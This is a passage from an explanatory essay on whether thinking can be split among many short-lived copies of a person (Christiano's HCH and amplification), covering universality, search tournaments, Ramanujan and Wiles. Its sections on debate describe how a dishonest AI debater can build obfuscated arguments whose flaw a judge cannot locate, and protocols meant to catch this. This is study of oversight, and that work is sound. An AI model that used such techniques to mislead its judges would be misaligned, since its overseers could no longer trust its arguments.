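Q′ is simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up less than 1/(2N) of the total. With 16 pieces per question, the threshold is 1/32. To meet this condition, each piece has to leave out about five bits of information about which question it came from.

"When did the bank fail?" passes easily, because it could come up in thousands of inquiries. "Is this adjustment to the weights better than the one my colleague suggested, considering everything we have tried since Monday?" probably doesn't pass, because it could hardly come up in any other inquiry. The copies can make progress on it only by finding smaller questions that don't depend on the whole history.

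Christiano accepts that the group can't always do this. Wei Dai gave the example of someone who has learned to translate between English and French by seeing many sentences in both languages. She may be able to translate a new sentence without knowing how she does it, so she can't tell others how to do the parts. Christiano would split the task anyway, so that nobody sees the whole sentence, and accept a worse translation. If the splitting continues, the group may end up knowing no French and have to recommend a dictionary. It would then translate worse than a single member working normally.

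This leaves a person who can respond only to, say, the billion most common questions. Christiano asks whether enough copies of this "impoverished overseer" could still become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck. They would certainly lack some knowledge that ordinary people have. He thinks this may be acceptable if the group can learn from the world around it, including from human experts, and keep what it learns in a shared record.

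If such a group is universal, a table of its members' answers to the billion questions could replace them. A machine that looked up entries often enough could reproduce all the group's reasoning. This table would closely resemble the rule book in Searle's room. Christiano calls the set of questions a "core" for reasoning, and thinks finding a small one would require a better understanding of intelligence than anyone has. If amplification works well, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that it will use a core people understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from humans.

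### When does the group know more than the procedure?

A group that carries out a procedure it doesn't understand may get good answers from it and still miss something important that the procedure has picked up. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to define a group that doesn't have this problem. He compares A, a system that answers questions, with C, which can be any computation, such as a chess program or a model of a particular person. A's beliefs are the answers it gives. For C, Christiano considers every reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what it does. For example, if a chess program gives up a pawn to gain time, we might say that it believes the time is worth more than the pawn.

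He then has to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too strict to require a more accurate answer to every question, because even true information can make some estimates worse. Dark clouds are a good reason to expect rain, but they mislead people on a cloudy day that stays dry. So Christiano brings in an outside judge. Let E be the judge's expectations, E₁ the first set of beliefs and E₂ the second. E₁ dominates E₂, from the judge's point of view, if

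E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose X is tomorrow's rainfall, and the judge learns that the group expects 12 millimetres while the computation expects 30. If the group dominates, she will expect 12. The same has to hold whatever else she learns about what the two believe.

A group A "epistemically dominates" a computation C if A's beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that we could reasonably ascribe to C. Some computations are too complicated for any fixed group, so the group may grow with C. Christiano writes A[C] for the group that deals with C, and wants it to be only slightly more powerful than C. The family of groups is "ascription universal" if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. When C is the long thinker, the group dominates her if we would always trust the group over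 her, whatever we learned about what each believes.

Christiano gives an example of how a group might learn to trust reasoning that its members didn't invent. A computation searches a great many programs and finds one that predicts poker hands well. The program reasons from the rules of poker and the assumption that Bob's eyes twitch more when he is lying. The group can examine the assumption separately, with twenty copies each checking one hand. Suppose that, for each hand, predictions based on the assumption gave 80% probability to what actually happened, while a coin toss would have given 50%. The 20 results are then about 12,000 times as likely if the assumption is right as they would be under guessing. A copy who had thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the assumption should now think they are about 12 to 1 in favour. The group can then follow the program's deductions and reach the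 same conclusions.

He is much less confident about methods that work without a known explanation. In one of his examples, a program predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to certain constraints and reading its forecast from one corner. The group can easily learn that the forecasts are good. But the rest of the table may also contain accurate information about the world, and the group has to find out what those entries mean, though there may be no explanation that a person could follow. If the one-day copies found something like Hessian-free optimization by trial and error, they too might be unable to explain why it trains networks quickly.

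The definition can exclude copies who reason well but know little. If the judge knows any fact that the group doesn't, the group can't dominate from her point of view. So if limiting what the copies can read removes some of their know-how, they are no longer ascription universal by our standards. Christiano suggests judging them from the viewpoint of someone who also lacks that know-how. A commenter asked why we should trust a viewpoint weaker than our own. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy with an AI system that would look safe to you if you knew little chemistry, although it might cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen. He also said that the problem came from a deficient definition, which he expected to change. He had not proved that HCH, or any other candidate, meets the definition.

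### Is the threshold in the person or in the session?

Christiano's examples vary both ability and time. The four-year-old has too little ability, and the adult with a few seconds has too little time. Yudkowsky also varied both when he wrote that he wasn't sure a system of people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. If such a system failed, we couldn't tell whether its members needed a higher IQ or a longer life.

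The two are hard to separate because a long enough session changes the person. A four-year-old given a ten-year session would be fourteen by the end. How much a copy can learn and still use before she has to stop probably matters most. This depends on how fast she learns, what she already knows and how long she has. If there is a threshold, a quick learner who already knows calculus might pass it with one day, while someone who knows only arithmetic might need a year.

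More time may not overcome every limit. Yudkowsky believes that a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build a trustworthy mind with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. If he is right, one person thinking for a long time would fail at this too, so this task wouldn't be a reason to prefer her to the group.

What a group can understand also depends on how it is organised. In a relay whose notes keep growing, progress eventually stops however long each session is, unless editors can keep the notes short enough to leave time for work. The threshold would then depend on whether the subject allows such short notes, which may be possible in number theory but not in diagnosing X-rays.

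To test for a threshold, researchers could choose a task that requires a concept the participants don't know and can't learn within one session. They would increase the number of sessions while keeping the length of each fixed, then repeat the experiment with longer sessions. If there is a threshold, groups with short sessions should eventually stop improving, while groups with long enough sessions should keep improving until they match people who had time to learn the concept. If every group stops improving, and longer sessions only move the stopping point, that would count against universality.

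The participants must not already know the concept, so adults who have studied calculus and language models trained on calculus textbooks would be poor subjects for Yudkowsky's challenge. Success would be more informative than failure. If people who knew only algebra invented something like Hessian-free optimization in one-day sessions and could explain why it works, Yudkowsky would be wrong about his own example. But if a hundred such people failed, Christiano could reply that his tree had more than a billion.

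## Can search and checking replace insight?

In December 1914, *The Strand Magazine* in London printed a puzzle about a house in the Belgian town of Louvain. Bhavana's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions* recounts that P. C. Mahalanobis, an Indian student at Cambridge, showed it to his friend, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In Quanta Magazine's (2016) version, a street has between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, and the task is to find the house where the numbers to its left have the same sum as the numbers to its right. On a street of eight houses, it would be number 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 and 7 + 8 are both 15.

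Mahalanobis had found the answer in a few minutes by trial and error. Ramanujan heard the problem while stirring a pan and immediately dictated a continued fraction, a fraction with another fraction in its denominator, and so on. By Mahalanobis's account, it gave his answer and also the answers for longer and longer streets. Ramanujan said that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

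Brief thinkers could solve the printed puzzle without any such flash. If the street has n houses and the house is number x, the numbers to its left add up to x(x − 1)/2 and those to its right to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. These are equal when

x² = n(n + 1)/2

There are 451 possible values of n, so each of 451 copies can test one. The copy with 288 works out 288 × 289/2 = 41,616, which is 204². The copy with 287 gets 41,328, which lies between 203² and 204², so she reports a failure, as do the other 449. In a few minutes, the group knows that the answer is house 204 on a street of 288, and that there is no other. (*On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number* applies the limits of 50 and 500 to the house number instead, but the answer is the same.)

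Multiplying the equation by eight and rearranging it gives

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

so (2n + 1)/x must be very close to the square root of 8. That root has a simple continued fraction:

√8 = 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + …))))

If we cut the continued fraction off after one term, then two, then three, and so on, we get 2/1, 3/1, 14/5, 17/6, 82/29, 99/35, 478/169 and 577/204. Flying Colours Maths shows that every second fraction solves the puzzle, with the house number x at the bottom and 2n + 1 at the top, where n is the number of houses on the street. So 17/6 gives house 6 on a street of eight, and 577/204 gives house 204 on a street of 288. Nobody can be sure that this is the fraction Ramanujan dictated, but it fits Mahalanobis's description.

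The 451 copies found one answer but nothing that would help locate the next. Searching streets of up to a million houses the same way would take a million copies and find only eight solutions. The continued fraction gives all eight in a few lines, and extending it gives the solutions for longer streets.

The copies could also search for a general rule. On streets of up to 500 houses, the possible values of x are 1, 6, 35 and 204. Suppose somebody suggests that each value might be a times the one before plus b times the one before that, where a and b are whole numbers from −10 to 10. There are 441 combinations, and only a = 6, b = −1 fits. It predicts that the next house is 6 × 204 − 35 = 1,189, and a copy can confirm this for a street of 1,681. Another copy might notice that if p = 2n + 1 and x solve the puzzle, then so do 3p + 8x and p + 3x, because

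(3p + 8x)² − 8(p + 3x)² = p² − 8x²

This line of algebra proves that there are infinitely many solutions. So the group could recover much of Ramanujan's answer, but only after somebody thought to look for a rule of that form.

### A knockout among all possible ideas

In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano argues that with considered judgment, being able to tell which of two things is better is enough to find the best of anything. A copy splits the possibilities into two groups, asks other copies for the best item in each, and compares the two winners. Those copies do the same with their groups, until each group contains one item. This is the knockout tournament from the house hunt, with every possible idea as an entrant.

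The split can require no thought, such as sorting proposals by their first letter. It can also depend on the subject. Copies looking for a way to reach the moon, for example, might sort proposals by energy source. Christiano adds that the copies can hold a tournament between search methods before using any of them. This partly answers the worry about who thinks of the right kind of rule, since the tournament can also compare kinds of rule.

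The number of entrants grows exponentially with the length of the idea. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 possible texts of one character, 729 of two, and 27ᴸ of L characters. English carries about one bit of information per character, so only roughly 2ᴸ of these texts are plausible English.

| Length of the idea | All possible texts | Plausible English texts | Rounds to compare all texts |
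|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters | 2 × 10¹⁴ | about 1,000 | 48 |
| 100 characters | 10¹⁴³ | about 10³⁰ | 476 |
| 500 characters | 5 × 10⁷¹⁵ | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 2,378 |

The tournament needs so few rounds that, if each comparison took an hour, 10¹⁴³ copies could choose among all texts of 100 characters in about 20 days. HCH can have that many copies because it is a definition, but nothing that people might build to approximate it can.

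Shah thinks that this doesn't rule out brute force. Iterated amplification aims to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰. If everyone in the tree consults two others and each round adds one level, 99 rounds would be enough, or perhaps a hundred times as many if the training is imperfect. He doesn't expect the tree's reasoning to look anything like one person's. By the estimate in the table, it could consider every plausible text of 100 characters once. That is long enough for "All bodies attract each other with a force that falls with the square of the distance", which has 85 characters. The tree could not come close to considering every plausible paragraph of 500 characters.

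Good judgment about unfinished ideas greatly shortens a search. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. Similarly, if somebody could tell after each character whether a text was on the right track, finding the best text of 100 letters and spaces would take at most 2,700 tests. Signals about real ideas are less reliable, but Polanyi's researcher, who senses that she is getting closer before she can say to what, has something like a faint signal, and may have needed years to learn to notice it.

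The comparisons may be as hard as the discovery. To see that the sentence about gravity is better than its rivals, somebody has to work out what orbits it implies, which took new mathematics. Copies can divide that work too, but then the tournament depends on whether people can split up difficult thinking, which was the original question. Even rare errors can eliminate the best idea. With 2¹⁰⁰ entrants, it has to win 100 comparisons, and if each goes the right way 99% of the time, it will win all of them only 37% of the time. The judges' preferences may also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case the winner depends on which ideas are compared first.

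### Could the copies match Ramanujan?

Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. One sceptic of HCH used him as a test, arguing that if HCH is universal in Christiano's sense, we should always be able to trust it over an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. The sceptic accepted that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, since other people have checked them that way. But he saw no reason to expect explicit steps to reproduce the intuitions behind the results, and no mathematician since has worked in quite the same style. Shah, who defends HCH, agreed on a podcast that flashes of intuition like Ramanujan's would be the hard cases for factored cognition.

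Wei Dai guessed that the copies would have to figure out how and why the theorem-prover works, then reason in the same way. He found this plausible but questioned how large a budget it would need. Christiano had assumed that if HCH can simulate a computation with a budget of N, it can also match that computation's insight with a budget of kN, for some modest k. Dai thought the required budget might grow much faster than N, because the copies might have to understand a very opaque algorithm and discover new theory, for example about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. If N is a million steps and k is 10, kN is ten million steps, while N² is a trillion.

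Another participant suggested a more modest rule for using HCH as a filter, under which the copies would reject any computation they couldn't understand within kN steps. This might keep out dangerous reasoning, but it could also keep out valuable insights like Ramanujan's.

Rafael Harth thinks that intuition is the wrong thing to worry about because, he argues, all thinking produces results without our seeing how the brain reached them. When someone catches a ball, her brain does something close to Newtonian physics, but she isn't aware of it. When she reads "8 × 5", the word "forty" comes to mind. When she feels that a conjecture is true and finds a proof two minutes later, the proof can't be why she believed it. Harth argues that people speak of intuition only when they can't explain the result afterwards.

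On this view, every scheme for dividing up thinking leaves one step that a single person must do alone. In HCH, a copy does this step when she turns the answers she has received into her own answer. In debate, the step is the judge's verdict on the last claim. Harth describes what a person can do in one such step as a library of mental operations that feel indivisible to that person. Most people's libraries include catching balls and multiplying small numbers. A chess master's also includes judging certain positions, and Ramanujan's included some operation that turned a puzzle about houses on a street into a continued fraction.

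The street puzzle therefore doesn't show that insight needs a long session. Ramanujan answered immediately, so a copy of him with ten minutes would have done as well. But a ten-minute copy of someone else couldn't acquire his library of operations, since Harth thought new ones usually come from talent and long experience. Harth doubted that HCH would become superintelligent, largely because people get better at splitting up problems as they learn, and the copies have little time to learn. Shah found this less convincing because a tree of 10³⁰ people could try a great many ways of splitting a problem.

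Harth was more hopeful about debate, where the judge doesn't have to find a good way to split the problem because a capable AI system proposes one. Harth only has to assume that every question has some argument for the right answer whose smallest pieces the judge can verify.

### Where checking is easy to divide

In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. If line 40 is "q" and it cites line 12, "p", and line 31, "if p then q", a copy needs only those three lines to check it. She doesn't have to know what the theorem is about or why anyone wanted to prove it. A million copies can check a million lines at the same time, even if the author needed ten years to find them one after another. Computers check proofs written in languages such as Lean in the same way.

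*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* extends this to work that involves human judgment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She writes instructions for finding the relevant experiments, discarding those with clear methodological flaws, and analysing the rest. One AI system follows the instructions and records every step, including its predictions of what a human expert would say about each experiment. A second system points to one step it considers wrong, and a human judges only that step. The judge's work stays about the same however long the record is, and the honest system needs little more computation than the task itself.

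This works because the whole argument is on paper. But an AI system, like an expert, may have learned shortcuts that would take very many steps to spell out for a layperson. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 to justify in full. Writing out all million seems wasteful when the debaters could write the first 1,000, pick the one in dispute, and expand only that, for a total of 2,000 steps. But the second debater has to know which of the first 1,000 to pick.

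### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which dishonest debaters often made arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses prime numbers. If 589 were prime, then by a theorem of Fermat's, dividing 2⁵⁸⁸ by 589 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 163, so 589 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 589 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 12 and none from 13 to 24. (Any number below 625 that isn't prime has a factor no larger than 24.) The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, and she can find out which by trying a few divisions. But if the number has 617 digits, like the RSA-2048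 challenge number that Barnes and Christiano use, she can show that it isn't prime but has no practical way to tell which range contains a factor. If she always knew which claim was false, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor, which would break a widely used kind of encryption.

The honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about her long and correct proof that the test for primes works. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since it is well known that factoring is hard and checking such a proof isn't. They were more worried by physics questions, where they found no clear difference between honest and dishonest arguments. In two honest arguments they examined, less than half of the reasoning filled about 30 boxes, and the largest disagreement about any final claim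 was between nearly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure.

Such arguments are easy to build. The debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She asserts it, argues that it supports her answer, and repeats. If her answer is wrong, she soon has enough false assumptions to derive it, without needing to know which of her claims are false.

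A judge who checks the steps of a long argument at random will rarely find a single error. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking ten will find it 1% of the time. If 100 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 65%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check thoroughly or if it would take many errors to overturn it. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in far more things than she could prove to a layperson step by step, because her confidence comes partly from concepts she has learned to trust through experience.

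This problem is less serious than it sounds for HCH as a definition, because unlimited copies can check every step or try every possible factor. Barnes and Christiano call it a possible "quantitative limitation", and it affects anyone who hopes to benefit from an enormous tree while looking at only a small part of it. The earlier results that debate can decide problems in PSPACE relied on debaters having unlimited computing power, so they would always know where the flaw was.

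### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which the second debater estimates probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process with that claim. She earns points in proportion to his error if she has the direction right, and loses points if she has it wrong. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

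Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which it is. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being it. Alice will probably pick a true claim, so Bob's 90% estimate that it is true will be off by only 0.1. If she hides another error in the same way one level down, he will be off by about 0.01. She can't earn much unless she knows something that he doesn't.

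An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires her argument to be stable. This means that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the main claim changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, the main claim might be that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ is 100.

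The main theorem has two parts. For a debate with d levels, an honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim and has a stable argument earns on average at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on almost every question. And for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average over all questions to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small margin. To earn what an honest prover earns, she therefore has to answer nearly everything correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows with 1/η² and with 2³q, that is 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of claims per step. Ten claims per step would already contribute a factor of about a billion, so q has to be small.

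The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to train him. It constructs him by repeatedly comparing his estimates with the truth, which nobody knows. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Bob can still be wrong on particular ones. In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and that three of them had found and fixed the error.

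Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Her problem was how to accept the honest arguments that look the same, and she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol rejects correct arguments when the prover can find only unstable ones. Because mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, the researchers suggest asking for a machine-checked proof of every mathematical claim and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. That would leave out long, delicate arguments that nobody knows how to formalise.

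*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems and shows the limits of any such protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If Alice says that two thirds of published papers support her when a majority don't, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't belong there, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol doesn't allow this argument.

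Bob catches a false answer through d levels with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels with 99 papers at each step and ρ = 4, that minimum is one in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false answer 95% of the time. Checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. Unlike the earlier protocol, this one works on each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does.

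Li and colleagues also prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the final questions are all different, no protocol can succeed with many fewer than ρᵈ questions to the human judge. The proof assumes that the protocol can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. For an argument in which every piece has to be true, ρ is the number of pieces per step, so ρᵈ is the total number of final claims. Under that assumption, there is no reliable way to check a long, fragile argument with far fewer questions than it would take to check every final claim.

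### When the most persuasive idea wins

A wide search can go wrong even if nobody in the group is dishonest. Christiano warned that a brute-force search may find an answer that is very persuasive but inaccurate. The judges in a tournament choose what looks best in the time they have, so the winner among a great many ideas may be the one that benefits most from their mistakes.

Suppose a tournament has a million wrong ideas and one right one, and the judges wrongly prefer only one in every 10,000 of the wrong ideas to the right one. That still leaves 100 persuasive wrong ideas, and if they also beat the other entrants, the right idea will almost certainly meet one of them and lose. With 10³⁰ entrants, there would be about 10²⁶ persuasive wrong ideas. For the right idea to have a good chance, the share of wrong ideas that fool the judges has to fall at least as fast as the number of entrants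 rises. Adding judges doesn't help much if they are copies that make the same mistakes.

A wider search can improve the result even when judges make mistakes. If the quality of ideas and the judges' random errors follow bell curves of about the same width, the winner's true quality keeps rising as the search grows, though only about 70% as fast as it would with perfect judges. Widening the search is most dangerous when a few ideas are far more persuasive than their quality justifies, because a larger search is more likely to include one.

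Some ideas can be tested in a way that persuasion can't affect. A copy who added up the numbers on both sides of house 203 would reject it, however persuasive the argument for it. For ideas without such a test, Christiano proposed several precautions. Before each step, a copy can ask whether it might introduce an error. The group can repeat comparisons in different ways and check whether the results agree. It can also ask, before anyone reads an answer, whether reading it would mislead her. But a copy has to answer that question too, and she needs to understand how the answer could mislead someone without being misled herself.

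Experiments with AI advisers show how much a judge's accuracy can depend on presentation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews studies in which a judge hears either one adviser or two who argue for opposite answers. Judges do worse with a single adviser than with a debate when the experimenters assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Hearing both sides doesn't fully protect the judge, because a liar can win a debate by being more convincing, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out. That paper proposes that the two sides work as if with a mediator, conceding what is valid in each other's arguments and narrowing the dispute to its central point.

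A long thinker can be fooled too, and may grow attached to a bad idea over the years. But if an idea impresses her in the first hour, she can work with it for six months and notice that it keeps failing in small ways, while a brief judge has only that first hour. The group can test the idea for longer by having later copies use it and record what goes wrong, as long as someone eventually reads the failures together and sees what they have in common.

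## Have breakthroughs needed one mind working for years?

The usual example of a discovery that took years of work in one mind is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles started in 1986 and finished in 1994, and he spent most of that time working alone and in secret. According to the theorem, the equation

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed in a 17th-century margin note that he had a proof, but nobody ever found it.

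Wiles had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since he was ten. He put it aside as a young researcher because the available methods were about 130 years old and seemed to lead nowhere. Instead he studied elliptic curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ − x. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture is that every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that a solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve that violates this conjecture. Wiles could now prove Fermat's theorem by proving enough of the conjecture, which most experts thought was out of reach.

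NOVA's *The Proof* (1997), a television documentary in which Wiles and his colleagues tell the story, gives roughly this timeline:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1986–1988 | Wiles looked for a strategy |
| By about 1989 | He found a way to compare elliptic curves with modular forms by counting related objects |
| Until summer 1991 | He tried to complete the count with Iwasawa theory, his subject as a student, and got stuck |
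| 1991–1993 | He dropped that approach and extended a new method by Matthias Flach |
| May 1993 | A sentence in a paper by Barry Mazur gave him the idea for the last remaining cases |
| Summer 1993 | Questions from his colleague Nick Katz exposed a gap in the extension of Flach's method |
| Early 1994 | Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor spent three months trying to repair it, without success |
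| 19 September 1994 | Wiles saw that the obstacle in Flach's method was exactly what he needed to make the Iwasawa approach work |

Wiles had learned much of the necessary mathematics before he began. According to a biography for the Abel Prize (2016), the two subjects he had specialised in were exactly the ones he needed. In his account for the Shaw Prize, he wrote that after five years he reduced the problem to a type of question he had studied at Harvard and in his first years at Princeton. Copies of Wiles from 1986 would have had this training too, but not what he learned afterwards, including why his unsuccessful attempts had failed.

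The last step depended on one of those failures. Wiles had gone back to Flach's method only to find out exactly why it didn't work, and what he found solved a problem in an approach he had abandoned three years earlier. A relay of people could have done the same only if their notes described the abandoned approach in enough detail for someone to see the connection. An editor trying to keep the notes short might reasonably have cut three-year-old work to a sentence.

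If the group kept a record of everything it tried, it could compare each abandoned approach with each new obstacle. Thirty of each would make only 900 pairs. But whoever compares a pair has to understand both the approach and the obstacle. Wiles said in *Solving Fermat*, an interview with NOVA, that a mathematician would need two or three months of detailed study to understand the error in his proof. In a relay, every newcomer would have to spend that long reading before working on this part of the argument. A copy of Wiles would probably learn it faster than most mathematicians, but would still need more than a day.

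Wiles compared his research to exploring a dark mansion. He would stumble around a room for about six months before finding the light switch, and he thought the sudden breakthroughs could not have happened without the stumbling. When he got stuck, he walked by a lake and let his subconscious work. He also had to stay interested for eight years. That would be easier for people who each think briefly, since none of them has to care about the problem for longer than one session.

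### What other people contributed

Other people contributed more than the story of the lone genius suggests. Ribet had done most of the work for his own proof without realising it. When he told Mazur over a cappuccino that he was trying to extend his argument, Mazur replied that he needed only one small addition. Wiles heard about Flach's paper at a conference from his old supervisor, John Coates.

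Katz's part shows that an outsider can check a long proof but needs to know what it is for. In early 1993 Wiles disguised part of his proof as a lecture course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The graduate students didn't know the purpose of the calculations, and within a few weeks they had all left. Katz, who did know, thought such material was almost impossible to follow without knowing its purpose. This is a bad sign for schemes in which each copy sees only a small question. Katz stayed to the end of the course but, like Wiles, missed the error. He found it that summer, when he spent two months going through the manuscript line by line and sent Wiles questions once or twice a day.

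### Poincaré on the omnibus

Henri Poincaré gave another famous account of mathematical discovery in a lecture to the Société de Psychologie in Paris. Around 1880 he spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain kind of function couldn't exist. He sat at his desk for an hour or two a day and tried many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs locked together. By morning he had shown that such functions did exist, and writing out the result took only a few hours.

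Henri Poincaré had been working on Fuchsian functions when he went on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with his conversation and checked the idea after he got home.

Poincaré was remembering these events nearly thirty years later, so some details may be wrong. But even by his account, he spent only weeks on failed attempts and then rest before each insight. He believed that his unconscious mind kept combining ideas while he rested, and that it could do so only after deliberate work. He also considered a simpler explanation, that the rest had merely refreshed him. Hadamard, whose book on mathematical invention grew out of this lecture, devoted separate chapters to the preparation and to the conscious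 work that follows an insight.

### What does a break do?

Psychologists use the term "incubation" for a period away from a problem. In a typical experiment, one group works on a problem, does something else for a while and then returns to it, while a control group works without a break. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that breaks help. According to *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, their analysis covered 117 studies and the average effect was d = 0.29, where d is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who took a break did better than about 61% of those who didn't.

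Breaks helped more on tasks with many possible answers, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, than on word and visual puzzles with a single solution. They also helped more when people had worked longer on the problem beforehand, and less when people had to do something demanding during the break. On word puzzles, doing an easy task during the break helped more than resting.

Later research supports the effect but not all of these conditions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, analysed 195 effect sizes from 52 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.393, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.253 to 0.533. In their data, it made no difference how demanding the task during the break was. Kazemian, Borhani and colleagues (2024), in *Some effects of sex and culture on creativity, no effect of incubation*, found no benefit from a break.

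Later studies have also cast doubt on the idea that an easy task helps by letting the mind wander. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* describes an experiment by Benjamin Baird and colleagues that compared an easy task, a demanding task, quiet rest and no break. Only people given the easy task improved. But researchers who later used similar tasks found no such advantage, and no link between how much people's minds wandered and how well they did.

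Nobody yet knows why breaks help. The review *Creativity* describes two kinds of explanation. The mind may keep working on the problem unconsciously, or the break may let people relax and forget the wrong ideas they were stuck on. If unconscious work explains the benefit, a copy who never returns to the problem loses it, because her session ends before that work can produce anything. If forgetting explains it, a fresh copy has the same advantage without a break, unless she picks up the wrong ideas from the notes or already has them.

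We could find out more by extending an experiment by Silveira, described in *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving*. She gave people a puzzle about joining pieces of chain into a necklace as cheaply as possible, and interrupted them 13 minutes after they got stuck. Some went back to work after a short questionnaire, while others took a four-hour break and then got their own notes back. Researchers could add a third group of newcomers, each given the notes of someone who got stuck. If the newcomers did as well as the people returning from a break, the break probably provided nothing that a newcomer with notes would lack.

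Even if a brief thinker loses the whole benefit of a break, extra copies may make up for it on problems of this size. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people picked at random scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while a break adds 0.29. Copies of one person differ less from each other, but if half the variation in scores comes from luck on the day, the better of two copies still averages 0.40 standard deviations above that person's usual score, and the best of three averages 0.60. This assumes that somebody can tell which answer is best.

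These experiments used short problems, so we can learn little from them about the three years between Wiles's first attempt with Iwasawa theory and his return to it. Breaks may matter more on hard problems, since longer preparation increases the effect and *Sleep on it, but only if it is difficult* (Sio, Monaghan and Ormerod, 2012) found that sleep improved performance only on difficult problems. A copy who lives for a single day can't return to a problem after a night's sleep.

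### Mathematics in public

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers started a project called Polymath to find out whether a large group could solve a research problem by each making many small contributions on a blog. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), written by participants in a later project, recounts what happened.

The first problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about strings of n digits in which each digit is 1, 2 or 3. A line is a set of three strings, like 1131, 1232 and 1333, in which some positions stay fixed and the others change together from 1 to 2 to 3. The theorem implies that if n is large enough, any set containing at least 1% of all the strings includes a complete line. Mathematicians had already proved it by a difficult method from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

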